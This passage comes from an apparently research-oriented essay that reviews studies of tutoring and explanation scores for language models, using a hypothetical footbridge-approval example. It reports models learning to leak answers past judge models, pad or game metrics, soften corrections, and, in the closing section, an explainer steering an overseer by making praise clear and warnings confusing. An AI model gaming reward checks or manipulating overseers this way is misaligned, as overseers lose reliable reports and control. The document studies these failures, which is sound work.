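*reward = success rate − w, otherwise*

The researchers trained separate tutors with different penalties and tested them on 500 new problems. A judge from another model family counted the leaks.

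| Tutor | Rise in student's success rate (percentage points) | Dialogues that gave away the solution |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 11.3 | 29.3% |
| w = 0 | 36.2 | 89.5% |
| w = 0.5 | 30.9 | 25.1% |
| w = 0.75 | 25.3 | 10.6% |
| w = 1.0 | 24.7 | 18.4% |
| w = 1.25 | 29.1 | 15.1% |
| w = 1.5 | 21.2 | 5.4% |

Without a penalty, training roughly tripled both the student's improvement and the share of dialogues that gave away the solution. This tutor had the highest success rate in the table, but a separate model that scores teaching quality, not used in training, rated it below the untrained tutor.

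Even the smallest penalty brought leakage below its level before training, and the student kept most of the improvement. Larger penalties generally reduced leakage further, though the tutor with w = 1.0 leaked more than the one with w = 0.75.

Suppose that stating the answer raises the student's success rate from 50% to 90%, and that the judge never objects to honest teaching. Stating the answer then adds 0.4 to the tutor's expected reward, but the tutor loses w if the judge catches it. With w = 0.5, the tutor still gains by stating the answer unless the judge catches it more than 80% of the time. With w = 1.5, catching it 27% of the time is enough to deter the tutor. A large penalty can therefore make up for a judge that misses many stated answers. In practice, though, judges do object to some honest teaching, and a large penalty also discourages hints that a judge might mistake for answers.

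At any penalty weight, the tutor can still raise its reward by revealing parts of the answer that the judge doesn't flag. Tutors with low penalties often used fragments, such as the question "2+3=?", which leave the student almost nothing to work out. In a stricter version of the experiment, any unfavourable verdict replaced the whole reward with −1. The tutor trained this way gave away the solution in 5.3% of dialogues and raised success by 12.6 points. The tutor with w = 1.5 gave it away at nearly the same rate but raised success by 21.2 points. It may have taught better, or it may have passed on more of the solution in forms that the judge didn't count. The test can't distinguish these possibilities, because the student could still see the tutor's words when it retook the same problem.

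Dinucu-Jianu and colleagues acknowledge that measuring learning properly would take a delayed test on different problems, and that they used only one student model and no people. Their simulated student also cooperated with the tutor. In *Evaluating Answer Leakage Robustness of LLM Tutors against Adversarial Student Attacks*, Zhao, Knežević and Käser (2026) found that tutors told not to reveal the answer often gave it away when a simulated student pressed for it.

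### Hiding the tutor's words

The penalty would matter less if leaked answers didn't help the student on the test. Macina, Kapur and Sachan (2026), in *The Assistance Dilemma*, tried to make such answers useless. Their student is tested on a new variant of the tutored problem, with the same solution structure but different numbers or a different story. For example, a student tutored on the sum of the prime factors of 85,085 must find the sum for 34,034. Before the test, the software also replaces every message from the tutor with the word "hidden", so the student sees only what it wrote itself.

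The student attempts each variant 16 times. If p₀ is its success rate before the dialogue and p₁ its success rate afterwards, the learning gain is

*Δ = (p₁ − p₀) / (1 − p₀), if p₁ > p₀*

*Δ = p₁ − p₀, otherwise*

When the student improves, this is the same calculation as the normalized simulatability gain.

The tutor must also pass two gates, each decided by three votes of a judge model. One requires everything it said to be correct. The other forbids handing over the solution, which includes naming the key method before the student has attempted anything. Phrasing the key step as a question counts as well, so "what do you get when you factor out x?" can fail. The reward is

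*Δ × γ, if the tutor passes both gates and Δ is positive*

*Δ, if it passes both gates and Δ is zero or negative*

*−0.2, if it fails either gate*

Here γ is a number between 0 and 1 that shrinks when the tutor writes or thinks at great length.

In the 2025 experiment, the penalty had to outweigh the extra success that telling produced. If telling no longer adds to Δ, the gates have no such gain to outweigh, and Macina and colleagues could use the same settings for tutors of 4, 9, 14 and 27 billion parameters. To find out what each part of the design contributes, they retrained the smallest tutor several times, leaving out a different part each time, and tested each version on 494 new problems. The last column shows how often an automatic scorer preferred the tutor's reply to a human teacher's.

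| Version of the 4-billion-parameter tutor | Gain on the new variant | Dialogues that handed over the solution | Preferred to human teacher |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full design | 0.25 | 31% | 78% |
| Without the gates | 0.23 | 61% | 65% |
| Rewarded on the tutored problem, not a variant | 0.23 | 47% | 56% |
| Tutor's words left visible | 0.24 | 13% (unreliable) | 65% |

The 13% in the last row is unreliable. That tutor often ran out of space while thinking, so about 27% of its messages reached the student empty and couldn't leak anything.

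Without the gates, the tutor handed over the solution about twice as often, but the measured gain hardly changed. The 95% confidence intervals for handover were 27% to 35% with the gates and 56% to 65% without them. For the gain, they were 0.21 to 0.29 with the gates and 0.20 to 0.27 without them.

The new test removed the reward for telling, but the tutor kept telling. Macina and colleagues conclude that "a behavior that costs nothing is not unlearned". Reinforcement learning has no systematic effect on behaviour that earns the same reward as the alternatives, so the model's existing habits tend to survive. Language models start with a strong habit of answering because their earlier training rewarded immediate help.

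This explanation fits the numbers, but the experiment doesn't directly show that an old habit survived. The untrained 4-billion-parameter tutor gave away the solution in 17% of dialogues, less often than either trained version did. But 70% of its messages were empty, so the 17% figure doesn't show how often it would have given away the solution if it had worked properly.

A tutor that tells the student the method can do well on this test because the student may copy the method into its own messages, which remain visible, and then apply it to the variant. During development, some tutors stated the answer and asked the student to repeat it, so the answer leaked through the student's notes instead of the tutor's words. The correctness gate now rejects such dictation. Other tutors filled the dialogue with filler and were rewarded for progress the student made by itself.

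The gain also distinguishes poorly between tutors. An untrained 14-billion-parameter model handed over the solution in 98% of dialogues and achieved a gain of 0.19, while Gemini 3.1 Pro did so in 5% and achieved 0.21. A city that ranked explainers by gain would therefore rate the two almost equally.

Telling this student the method may be fine if the student can then solve a new problem. The student is a frozen language model, so training never changes it, and it keeps nothing from the dialogue except the text in front of it. The argument against telling comes from research on human learners, who tend to retain less of what they read than of what they work out. A frozen model has no long-term memory in which this difference could appear. The preference for the gated tutor in the table comes from an automatic scorer of teaching style, so it doesn't settle the question either. We therefore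 know that the gates changed how the tutor behaves, but not whether they would help a person learn more.

The follow-up also retested a tutor from the 2025 work, which gave away the solution in 83% of dialogues, against 93% for the model it was trained from. The 2025 judge had found leaks in only 29.3% of the untrained model's dialogues. The studies differ in several ways, but much of the discrepancy probably comes from what their judges count as giving away a solution. On new variants with the tutor's words hidden, the 2025 tutor produced a gain of 0.13 and the untrained model 0.14. The training had looked successful on the original test but made no visible difference on this one.

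### What the tutor stopped doing

A reward can also reduce good teaching that it fails to measure. Macina and colleagues compared the teaching moves of their 27-billion-parameter tutor before and after training, in simulated dialogues based on real lessons. Explaining fell from 18.5% of moves to 3.9%, and supplying answers fell from 15.5% to 2.2%. Requests for the student to justify an answer rose from 9.0% to 21.8%, although they are not named in the reward.

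Requests for independent work disappeared. Good teachers gradually withdraw their support so that the student learns to manage without it, but the benefit appears over several problems, and each training dialogue covered only one. An explainer trained this way would have little reason to let the footbridge engineer check a calculation by herself, even though she will eventually have to.

These results come from mathematics problems and a single student model, and a tutor may learn to exploit that model's particular weaknesses. The comparison of versions used one training run per version, and only with the smallest tutor. The largest tutor handed over solutions in 9% of dialogues both before and after training, although the design improved the measured gain.

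### Explanations that make the solution likely

*Reinforcement Learning Teachers of Test Time Scaling* (Cetin, Zhao and Tang, 2025) did measure what students could do afterwards on unrelated problems. The experiment gave a 7-billion-parameter teacher model a problem and its solution and asked for an explanation connecting them. Other models were trained on these explanations, then tested without help on competition mathematics and graduate-level science.

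Training new students for every draft would have been far too slow, so the reward used a quicker measure with two parts:

*reward = likelihood of the solution − λ × surprise*

The likelihood part is the average log-probability that a student model assigns to each word of the known solution after reading the explanation. Used alone, it would reward an explanation that just repeats the solution. The surprise part is meant to prevent this. The teacher writes with the solution in view, while the student sees only the question and the explanation so far. At each word, the researchers compute the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the two models' predictions of the next word. A step that makes sense only to somebody who already knows the answer produces a large divergence and lowers the reward.

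A teacher trained with λ set to zero learned to repeat the solution, and its explanations became much shorter. Students trained on them averaged 34.1% on the three main tests, down from 39.2% before training. With the full reward, students averaged 49.5%. Both teachers learned to raise the probability that the student model assigned to the solution, but only the teacher with the full reward wrote explanations that improved students' scores.

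This is good evidence that a repaired score can survive a real training run. Cetin and colleagues also had the teacher write 16 explanations for every problem, ranked them by reward and trained a separate student on each rank. Students trained on higher-ranked explanations did better, with a correlation of 0.89. However, the teacher wrote those explanations before its reinforcement learning, so the correlation describes its base distribution, not the optimized one. The evidence about optimized explanations is the 49.5% result after 125 training steps.

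The surprise penalty applies to new ideas as well as leaked answers, because an explanation of something new to the student has to include at least one step the student wouldn't have predicted. This problem would grow with the capability gap. When the researchers removed two small terms that put extra weight on the most extreme single words, the teacher reduced the penalty by padding its explanations with repetitive steps, which made the hard steps count for less in the average. The students still reached 47.4%, so the padding did much less damage than the repetition had.

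### Diagnoses revealed too early

The same shortcut appeared in medical teaching. He, Yang and colleagues (*ClinTutor-R1*, 2026) built a tutor that leads several simulated medical students through a case, as a senior doctor would on a ward round. In early experiments, they rewarded the tutor when the group reached the correct diagnosis. It learned to reveal the diagnosis early, so the students never had to examine the evidence. When the reward emphasized friendliness, the tutor sometimes softened or withheld corrections when a student had drawn a dangerous conclusion. The paper doesn't report how often these failures occurred.

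He and colleagues replaced the single goal with a list of criteria, most of them scored by a judge model, that cover both how the tutor questions the group and whether its medicine is correct. A serious failure, such as unsafe advice, triggers a veto that replaces the whole reward with −15. The veto applied to 8–12% of responses early in training and fewer than 2% later. They take this as a sign that the tutor learned the limits, but the same decline would appear if it had learned to write unsafe advice that the judge overlooks. An independent check is needed to tell which happened. They also asked 200 medical students to try the tutor, and it received the highest average rating of the systems compared, but these ratings have the weaknesses of any self-report about learning.

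Many studies in this field could not detect such failures. *Do LLM Tutors Actually Teach?* (Adak, Hazra et al., 2026) examined 88 studies of tutoring with language models. Of these, 77 evaluated the quality of the teaching, but only 34 measured any later outcome for the learner or the task. Recent systems still rely on judges. *PEARL* (2026) trains its tutor on a judge's scores for several aspects of teaching, and *TACT* (2026) combines a judge's score with an explicit penalty for leaked answers.

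The survey also describes a more encouraging case, a five-month high school trial in which reinforcement learning chose the order and difficulty of practice problems. Students who followed the adaptive order did better on an unassisted final exam than those who followed a fixed one. A system that chooses the next problem has far fewer ways to leak an answer than one that writes the tutor's sentences.

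### Simulators that don't need the explanation

In automated simulatability tests, prior knowledge can be a bigger problem than leakage. *Limitations of Automated Simulatability* (Poché, Jourdan and colleagues, 2026) examines tests in which a language model, the simulator, predicts how a text classifier will label new texts, such as short biographies sorted by profession. The simulator first receives some combination of examples and explanations, then predicts the classifier's labels without further help.

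The classifier had mislabelled half of the test texts, so a simulator that always gave the correct label would score 0.5. Yet simulators that received only the task description and the class names, with no explanations or examples of the classifier's behaviour, scored above 0.7 on several datasets. To reach 0.7, they must have matched at least 40% of the classifier's mistakes, presumably because the same ambiguous texts misled both models.

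Adding explanations produced small gains for three of the four simulators, and the fourth showed the reverse pattern. One explanation method gave words such as "Ph.D." and "Professor" as evidence against the class "dentist", while another gave "teeth" and "Dentistry" as evidence for it. Both methods averaged a score of 0.712 on the set of professions that included dentists. Telling the simulator to imitate the classifier generally lowered its score.

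The simulatability gain removes the credit for prior knowledge, but if nearly all explanations then get similar scores, a developer who picks the highest-scoring one is selecting mostly on noise.

Researchers had already tried to prevent the simulator from solving the task by itself. They replaced the class names with labels such as "Class_0", so the simulator had to learn what each label meant and could not guess the answer from the text alone. Poché and colleagues tested this remedy with a deliberately empty explanation, which only matched labels to class names, such as Class_0 to "surgeon", without describing how the classifier recognizes a surgeon. This explanation outscored every real concept-based method, so a developer who used the test to choose a method would have chosen the empty explanation.

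Removing the class names from the explanations wouldn't fully solve this, because a synonym or a description of operating theatres would reveal the same thing. Poché and colleagues recommend always comparing against the empty explanation, testing more of the classifier's errors and choosing tasks that simulators can't already solve. Explanations helped most with classes that were hard to tell apart, such as anger and annoyance. The simulators had at most 15 billion parameters and did not reason before answering. Stronger ones might make better use of explanations, but they might also solve more of the tasks without them.

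### Correcting the score for leakage

Hase's group had proposed a statistical remedy in 2020. They measure whether an explanation leaks by showing it to the simulator without the input. If the simulator can predict the model's output from the explanation alone, it counts as leaking. The leakage-adjusted score (LAS) then averages the improvement in prediction separately for leaking and non-leaking explanations and gives the two groups equal weight:

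*LAS = ½ × (average gain among leaking explanations + average gain among non-leaking explanations)*

Suppose 900 of 1,000 explanations leak and raise the simulator's accuracy from 60% to 100%, while the other 100 mislead the simulator and lower its accuracy from 60% to 40%. The ordinary gain is 34 points, but the adjusted score is only 10 because it gives the two groups equal weight.

Hase and colleagues don't treat leakage as a fault in itself. By their measure, human explanations leaked the answer about 85% of the time on one dataset and 97% on another, because people who explain a choice usually mention what they chose. The adjustment for leakage is meant to show whether an explanation contains anything besides the answer.

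It does this only partly, because the gain from leaking still counts. An explainer that states the output in most cases, and writes something harmless and irrelevant in the rest, would gain 40 points in the leaking group and 0 in the other. Its adjusted score would be 20, although it has explained nothing. The explainer also controls which explanations leak, so it can influence the groups the correction relies on.

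The measure of leakage is imperfect. Three of the researchers took the simulator's place for 600 cases. They could predict the output from the explanation alone for 87 (41%) of the 214 explanations that the simulator had classed as non-leaking. Ratings from crowd workers don't solve this problem, since the best predictor of a high rating was whether the explanation leaked the answer.

The study then optimized explanations directly. The training objective rewarded explanations that helped the simulator when it saw both the input and the explanation, and penalized those that gave away the output by themselves. In the clearest case, leakage fell from 85.6% to 75.2%. Under the more stable of two training methods, only one of the four changes in the adjusted score was statistically significant, and that score improved but stayed negative. The models were tiny by today's standards, so the results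 are weak evidence of how far a modern explainer could push such a score. They do show that penalizing leakage doesn't automatically produce informative explanations.

### Which repairs close a route

A repair blocks one way of raising the score if nothing the explainer writes can affect the score that way. Measuring the student's success before the dialogue keeps the tutor from getting credit for prior knowledge, because the tutor can't change a baseline that already exists. To also remove credit for progress the student would have made alone, the evaluation needs a comparison group with equal time and no tutor. Taking the explanation away before the test prevents the student from looking up answers in it, and testing on a new problem makes the answer to the original one useless.

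Each of these measures leaves a related way to raise the score without understanding. When the tutor's words disappeared, the student's notes could still contain the answers. A student who can't reuse a memorized number on a new variant can still reuse a memorized template. If the footbridge quiz asks about a lighter deck, the engineer can put the new weight into the formula she was given, which includes the wrong damping value, and get exactly the answer the explainer would have given.

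Penalties, gates, vetoes and leakage indicators leave leaking possible and rely on detecting it. Optimization then favours the leaks that the detector misses. In the 2025 tutoring experiment, every leak that escaped the judge raised the student's success, so training pushed the tutor towards undetected leaks. In the 2026 version, an undetected leak brought no more reward than honest teaching did, and a fairly simple gate was enough to halve the handovers. A detector is therefore much safer when the test already gives leaking no advantage over teaching.

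A new problem offers less protection when the explainer is better at predicting it. Changing 85,085 to 34,034 defeats a memorized answer, but a capable explainer could easily foresee such a change and rehearse the student for it. The examiner therefore needs questions that the explainer can't anticipate, or a range of questions so wide that preparing the student for all of them would amount to teaching the subject.

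## Scores checked against what the explained system really does

Counterfactual simulatability is the strongest practical candidate for a comprehension score that survives optimization, because the city can check the engineer's predictions by running the system on the altered designs. A well-written explanation might raise the score a judge model gives, but it can't change the system's output in that run.

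### What running the system settles

Suppose the city waits until the explainer has delivered its explanation, then draws n altered designs at random and asks the engineer to predict the verdict on each. By Hoeffding's inequality, a standard result in statistics, there is at least a 95% chance that her measured accuracy lies within

*√(ln 40 / 2n)*

of her accuracy over all such designs. With 1,000 designs the margin is 4.3 percentage points. With 50, which is closer to what one engineer could manage, it is 19 points. The formula contains nothing about the explainer, so it holds however capable the explainer is. If the city uses the same designs to choose among many drafts, the winner's score will again include some luck, but a fresh set of designs corrects this. (She could also give probabilities instead of yes or no, and the city would then need a proper scoring rule, which rewards honest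 probabilities.)

This is a real guarantee, but it covers only how well this reader predicts this system on designs drawn in this way. The explainer may be able to influence all three. It can tailor the explanation to the reader or to the designs it expects in the test. When a language model explains its own decisions, training for the score can also change those decisions.

Karvonen and colleagues found that a score of this kind can be hard to raise at all. They asked Claude Opus 4.8 to predict whether a given edit to a prompt would change another model's behaviour, with or without help from three tools that describe the model's internal activity. The tools had been useful in earlier tests on models with implanted quirks, but none of them improved these predictions. The researchers then had Claude Fable 5 spend a night optimizing the prompts and settings for each tool, and the predictions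 still didn't improve. The tools' descriptions usually mentioned both the edited feature and the behaviour, but this didn't raise the score because it didn't help predict the outcome. In one tool's output, a judge model found an explicit causal link between the two for only 0.6% of the edits that changed the behaviour.

### How much explanations help before any optimization

Mayne and colleagues measured a baseline for how much language models' explanations help predict the models' judgments. They had 18 models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro, make binary judgments, such as whether a patient has heart disease, and explain them. For most tasks, they paired each case with a real record from the same dataset that differed in at most two features. Five simulators then predicted the model's judgment on the second case. Across 7,000 pairs, the explanations raised accuracy by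 3.8 to 10.8 percentage points, depending on which model wrote them, eliminating 11.0% to 36.5% of the simulators' errors.

No model's explanations brought average accuracy above 83%, and randomness in the models' judgments explains only part of the remaining error. For Gemma 3 27B, the explanations removed 35% of the errors, while a simulator that always predicted the model's most likely judgment would have removed 91%.

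The averages also hide some bad cases. On moral dilemmas about self-driving cars, explanations from Gemma 3 12B increased the simulators' errors by 30%. Across the models the researchers checked, all five simulators were wrong after reading the explanation in about 6% to 15% of cases. In one dilemma, GPT-5.2 let a car continue into four men instead of swerving into four women, explaining that it avoids active intervention. When the researchers swapped the men and women, it swerved. Mayne and colleagues call their measure an average-case metric and warn that it may not be enough where safety requires a worst-case guarantee.

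Much of the gain has little to do with a model's knowledge of itself. When the researchers replaced each explanation with one from a model in a different family that had given the same answer, most of the benefit remained. The Claude 4.5 models' own explanations removed 30.2% of errors, and the substitutes removed 28.0%. Self-explanations did consistently better across five model families, but by only 1.7 to 4.3 points.

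*Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* (Hong and Roth, 2026) found a similar pattern in questions about Wikipedia passages. A Llama model's reasoning improved predictions of its own answers by 24.0 points and predictions of other models' answers by 18.2 points on average. An explainer can therefore gain a large part of the score by clarifying the task, so that the simulator can better guess what almost any competent model would answer. The engineer may find this useful, but she doesn't learn from it about the particular system whose recommendation she has to sign.

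Another part of the gain came from correcting the simulators' tendency to predict too often that altering a case would change the verdict. When the verdict had stayed the same, Qwen3-32B wrongly predicted a change 39% of the time without an explanation and 20% of the time with one. An explainer could probably get some of that gain by ending every explanation with a remark that small changes rarely affect its verdict, which might be true but wouldn't explain the case at hand. The city could guard against this by giving the same remark to the comparison group, much as an empty explanation served as the comparison for text classifiers.

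### Training a model on the outcome check

These explanations came from models that nobody had trained for the score. Hase and Potts (2026), in *Counterfactual Simulation Training for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness*, did train for it. The explanation in their experiments is the chain of thought, the reasoning that a model writes before it answers. Every question has two options, and the training works as follows:

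1. The researchers build pairs of questions. In the cue version, the original question contains a planted hint, such as a remark that a Stanford professor favours option B, and the altered question omits it. In the generic version, a language model writes a related question, for instance by changing "most" to "least". The researchers try to keep only those on which the simulator and the model disagree about the right answer, so that the simulator can't succeed by solving the question itself.
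2. The model answers both questions, and the researchers save its reasoning on the original one. They take one sample of this reasoning in the cue version and 16 in the generic version.
3. The simulator predicts the model's answer to the altered question, once from the original answer alone and once with the reasoning as well.
4. Reasoning that led to a correct prediction becomes a good example, and reasoning that led to a wrong one becomes a bad example. If no sample succeeded, an untrained copy of the model rewrites the reasoning, in up to ten attempts, until the simulator predicts correctly.
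5. Training makes the good examples more likely and the bad ones less likely. Examples get extra weight if the reasoning turned a wrong prediction into a right one, or a right one into a wrong one.

The process then starts again from the second step with the updated model, for up to six rounds. Apart from a small constant that keeps the calculation stable, the quantity that training minimizes is

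*loss = −R × log p(good) − 0.4 × R × log(1 − p(bad))*

where p is the probability that the model gives to an example and R is the example's weight.

For the cue version, Hase and Potts don't report plain accuracy. The training cues changed gpt-oss-120b's answers to general-knowledge questions only 35% of the time, so a simulator that always predicted "no change" would be right in 65% of cases without detecting anything. They use the geometric mean of two rates instead:

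*G-mean = √(share of influenced answers detected × share of uninfluenced answers correctly cleared)*

A simulator that never detects an influence scores zero on this measure.

The main reported gain on planted cues was 35 points, with a range of 31 to 48 across four datasets. On logical inference problems, the simulator detected 12% of influenced answers before training and 87% afterwards, with false alarms below 3%. A simulator that saw only the model's answers did not improve, so the gain came from the reasoning. After training, the model typically worked out its own answer and then wrote that it was deferring to the professor.

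Simulator accuracy rose by only about 2 points on generic questions. The two headline figures use different measures, so their ratio means little. On general-knowledge questions, accuracy fell slightly.

### Which inputs the test contains

The larger gain extended to new examples of the same kind. With rewriting, the G-mean reached 81% on cues absent from the model's training. A smaller model trained on general-knowledge questions improved by 28 to 47 points on three other datasets.

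Training helped much less with dissuading cues, which mark an option as wrong instead of recommending one. In experiments with Qwen3-235B, training on persuading cues raised the G-mean from 34% to 72%, while training on dissuading cues raised it only from 53% to 57%. The model fitted the dissuading examples in its training data perfectly but did not learn to report such influences in general. Hase and Potts suspect that language models' known difficulty with negation is the cause. They also saw no transfer between the cue version and the generic version.

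A further experiment suggests why the generic gains were so small. The researchers moved the cue from the original question to the altered one, so the model had to guess at a cue it couldn't see and describe in advance how it would respond. It might discuss a note in the answer key when the test was going to mention a professor, and then its reasoning didn't help the simulator. Training worked best when the model could tell from the original question what the test would be about.

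A fixed style of test can reward incomplete explanations. If a city's altered designs always change the deck weight, optimization favours an explanation that covers deck weight thoroughly and leaves out the soil. Chen and colleagues' measure of precision is even more vulnerable, because it counts only the questions that the explanation covers, and the explainer chooses those. In one experiment, Mayne and colleagues also let the two cases differ in up to five features, and the explanations helped less as the number of differences grew.

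Herrewijnen, Muscato and colleagues (2026) argue in *From Plausible to Actionable* that artificially altered inputs can contain hidden patterns that a model could exploit to pass a test of its explanations. Theirs is an opinion paper and doesn't demonstrate such an exploit. Using pairs of real records, as in the study of 18 models, reduces the risk.

Randomly sampling from a wide range of designs makes a test less predictable, but it can miss rare behaviour that is very important. Suppose the system approves anything that uses one unusual type of bearing, which appears in one design in 1,000. A test with 100 random designs has a 90% chance of containing none of them. An explanation that omits the bearing rule loses at most 0.1 percentage points of true accuracy, although that rule could be the most important fact about the system.

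### A system that makes itself easier to predict

Training can change the behaviour that the outcome check treats as fixed. On everyday moral judgments and law questions, two of the four datasets in the generic version, the simulator improved even when it saw only the model's original answer. The gain there came from more predictable answers, not from better explanations. On the other two datasets, the reasoning contributed more after training. Access to it added 1.5 points on both before training, and afterwards it added 2.4 points on logical inference and 3 points on judgments about justice.

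Hase and Potts describe a less obvious version of the same problem. Reasoning can correct a simulator's prediction only when the simulator would otherwise be wrong, and in the cue version this usually happens when the cue has changed the model's answer. Giving such examples extra weight therefore rewards the model for being influenced by the cue as well as for reporting the influence. They chose a weight of 5 because it kept the rate of influence roughly constant in large models, and they warn that a larger weight can raise it. A poorly chosen weight could make a model defer to professors more often while also making it more transparent about doing so.

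Subtracting the simulator's accuracy without the explanation doesn't prevent this. Suppose the footbridge system starts to approve every bridge shorter than 40 metres and reject every longer one, and its explanation states that rule. The engineer would never have guessed such a crude rule, so the explanation raises her accuracy from 70% to 100%. Her normalized gain is 1, the maximum, and the explanation is true, but the system no longer considers damping, soil or crowds.

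The cleanest defence is to freeze the system that makes the decisions and train only a separate explainer. This gives up any advantage a model has in explaining itself, but the comparison across model families suggests that advantage is small. If one model does both jobs, developers can penalize changes in its decisions. Hase and Potts took a step in this direction by mixing the model's existing answers to altered questions into the training data, and its accuracy on the original questions usually fell by only 1 or 2 points.

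Even a modest drift in a model's behaviour makes the labels less reliable. Karvonen and colleagues point out that the correct predictions come from experiments on the original model, so they become outdated as training changes it, and anyone who repeats the procedure has to deal with this. In a preliminary test, the researchers penalized changes in a small model's ordinary responses. The model's behaviour then hardly changed, but its predictions about itself were no better than without the penalty.

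*Introspective Coupling* (Guo, Ruis and colleagues, 2026) found that stale labels can do less harm than this suggests. An 8-billion-parameter model was trained to state how its answer would change if a cue disappeared, using labels collected before training. The training penalized changes in the model's answers, but its behaviour still drifted somewhat. When the old and new behaviour called for different explanations, the model's explanation fitted the new behaviour 79%, 82% and 63% of the time on three tasks. Without the penalty, behaviour drifted further and the explanations fitted the old model better.

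In another experiment, the model's explanations followed its current behaviour even when only about 70% of the answers in the labels matched that behaviour, but the effect collapsed at 60%. Each model learned a single, narrow task built around cues, and Guo and colleagues leave open whether the effect holds for broader explanations. Within those limits, the penalty makes it harder for the model to simplify its decisions and helps its explanations reflect the changes that still occur.

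None of these defences helps if the system behaves differently when the city tests it than it does in use. Mayne and colleagues occasionally saw signs that models recognized the researchers' questions as an evaluation.

### Weak and strong readers

Karvonen and colleagues also trained models to write open-ended explanations, and the results depended heavily on the reader. An automated investigator looked for odd behaviour in responses to real users' prompts, then edited the prompts to find the cause. For example, Gemma 3 27B misstated the range of a function called randomNum(max, min) in 26 of 30 responses, but in only 1 of 30 after the investigator renamed the parameters "a" and "b". The investigator concluded that the original names had caused the errors and wrote an explanation that cited the experiments as evidence.

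The researchers then trained two models, with 8 billion and 397 billion parameters, to reproduce explanations like this when asked about their own behaviour. Five simulators, ranging from Gemma 3 12B to Claude Opus 4.8, read the explanations of new cases and predicted whether particular edits would change the behaviour. The untrained models' explanations had not helped the simulators. After training, the explanations helped the weak simulators but made the strong ones less accurate. According to Karvonen and colleagues, the trained models named specific edits with great confidence and were often wrong. The strong simulators already predicted well from the conversation alone, so believing a wrong explanation was more likely to spoil a correct prediction.

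The models learned to imitate written explanations and weren't rewarded for the simulators' accuracy, so this isn't an example of Goodhart's law. The experiment shows that the score depends on which simulator makes the predictions. The weak simulators did predict more outcomes correctly after the explainers were trained. A developer who used a weak simulator to choose between the original and trained explainers would have picked the trained ones, while a developer with a strong simulator would have kept the originals. We don't know which choice would have been better for a human engineer.

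Mayne and colleagues found a milder form of this dependence. Their three weaker simulators gained about 11 to 12 points from explanations and the two stronger ones gained about 5, but none did worse on average. They studied judgments about tidy records, and a model's reasons for such judgments are easier to state than the causes of a strange mistake in a long conversation.

Studies also disagree about which form of explanation helps most. In Hong and Roth's experiments, step-by-step reasoning improved a simulator's predictions by 18 to 24 points, whereas explanations written after the answer added only 3 to 4. But Mayne and colleagues found that the Qwen 3 models' short explanations for users helped more than their reasoning, which was about five times as long. Hong and Roth also trained a small student model on the explanations instead of showing them to a simulator. The two tests agreed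 well about step-by-step reasoning, but much less about explanations that listed the most influential sentences or words. Hong and Roth leave open how closely any simulator's performance matches human understanding.

An explainer trained against one simulator could learn habits that help only that simulator. The direct test would be to train with one simulator and score the result with several others. In Hase and Potts's main experiments, the simulator that sorted the training examples also produced the final scores. They repeated the training with other simulators and found improvements with each, so the method doesn't depend on one particular simulator. But these results don't show whether reasoning trained for one simulator would help a different one, or a person.

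Planted cues give some reason for optimism, because a plain statement that the model deferred to a professor should be useful to any reader. Generic questions are more worrying, because the gains there are so small that a few habits suited to one simulator could account for much of them.

The optimization method also mattered. When Hase and Potts used reinforcement learning without rewriting, the reasoning grew from 137 to 187 words on average, and the G-mean on new cues levelled off at around 67%, compared with 81% for rewriting. Hase and Potts think that longer reasoning tended to be more faithful at the start and that reinforcement learning strengthened this association. The extra length was unnecessary, since the reasoning stayed about as long as before with rewriting. However, rewriting had an advantage because its instructions told the model to state the cue's influence explicitly.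 Writing those instructions required knowing what a good explanation should contain, which developers would rarely know when the explainer knows more than they do.

### Predicting a verdict and judging it

Even with all of these problems solved, an engineer who predicts every verdict may only be reproducing the system's mistakes. Suppose one explanation is that the system approves a bridge when its calculated sway is below the legal limit, and a longer one adds that the calculation uses a damping value from a bridge with a heavier deck. If every test design comes with its calculated sway, she can predict every verdict from either explanation, so both score 100%. Only the longer one gives her a chance to notice the flaw. Optimizing for the score doesn't reward the explainer for including the extra sentence, and if the developers also penalize length, the explainer is rewarded for leaving it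 out.

Across the 18 models, explanations improved the simulators' predictions by 11.9 points when the models expressed high confidence and by 4.5 points when they expressed low confidence. But the high-confidence judgments were correct only 57% of the time, compared with 68% for the low-confidence ones. Explanations can therefore be most useful for predicting a model in cases where it is no more likely to be right. These figures don't show that confidence makes judgments worse, because the models seldom chose low confidence and the figures pool very different tasks.

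Sometimes an explanation helps people both predict a model's answers and judge whether they are right. In one of Hase and Potts's examples, a trained model works out that doubling the Sun's mass would double its pull on Mars, then answers "four times as much" because a note in the question marks that option as correct. From this explanation, a simulator can predict what the model would answer without the note, and a reader who knows some physics can see that its actual answer is wrong. But the training rewards only the prediction, so a model that openly follows bad advice can score perfectly. Hase and Potts deliberately take no position on which evidence a model should rely on.

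Herrewijnen and colleagues point out that a faithful explanation can accompany a wrong answer and may be too technical for the person who has to act on it. They want researchers to also test whether explanations help people make better decisions. The city could do this with existing footbridges whose sway engineers have already measured. It would show the overseer the system's verdict and explanation for each bridge and ask whether the verdict was correct. A persuasive explanation can't change the measured sway, just as it can't change the result of running the system. But the test needs cases where the correct verdict is already known, and these are scarcest for new kinds of design, where the city depends most on a system with more expertise than its engineers.

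## An explainer that can predict the overseer: adversarial Goodhart

When nobody knows the correct verdict on a new kind of bridge, a comprehension score depends almost entirely on the engineer's own answers. An explainer that can predict those answers could raise the score by influencing them, regardless of what the bridge is like. If this serves a goal the city doesn't share, the failure is adversarial Goodhart.

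Manheim and Garrabrant distinguish two ways this can happen. In one, adversarial misalignment, the agent starts with its own goal and exploits somebody else's selection on the metric. Suppose the explainer wants the footbridge approved. It might write as many drafts that warn about the bridge as drafts that praise it, but make the praise easy to answer questions about and the warnings confusing. A random sample of its drafts would look balanced, but the city delivers only the top-scoring drafts, and nearly all of those favour approval. Similarly, in Manheim and Garrabrant's simplest model, the agent's steering can be uncorrelated with its goal over all cases and show up only among the cases that the metric selects.

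The other form is the cobra effect. The name comes from a story, possibly a legend, in which British authorities in colonial India paid for dead cobras and people began to breed them. Here the agent needs no prior goal, because whoever offers the reward creates one. Developers who train an explainer on comprehension scores do the same thing, so the pessimistic argument below doesn't depend on a hidden agenda. It has four premises:

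1. The score depends only on the overseer's observable responses.
2. Some explanations lead to passing responses but leave the overseer with false beliefs that matter for her decision.
3. A sufficiently capable explainer can find such explanations.
4. The score ranks them at least as high as honest ones.

If all four hold, optimizing the score doesn't protect against misleading explanations, though it won't necessarily produce them.

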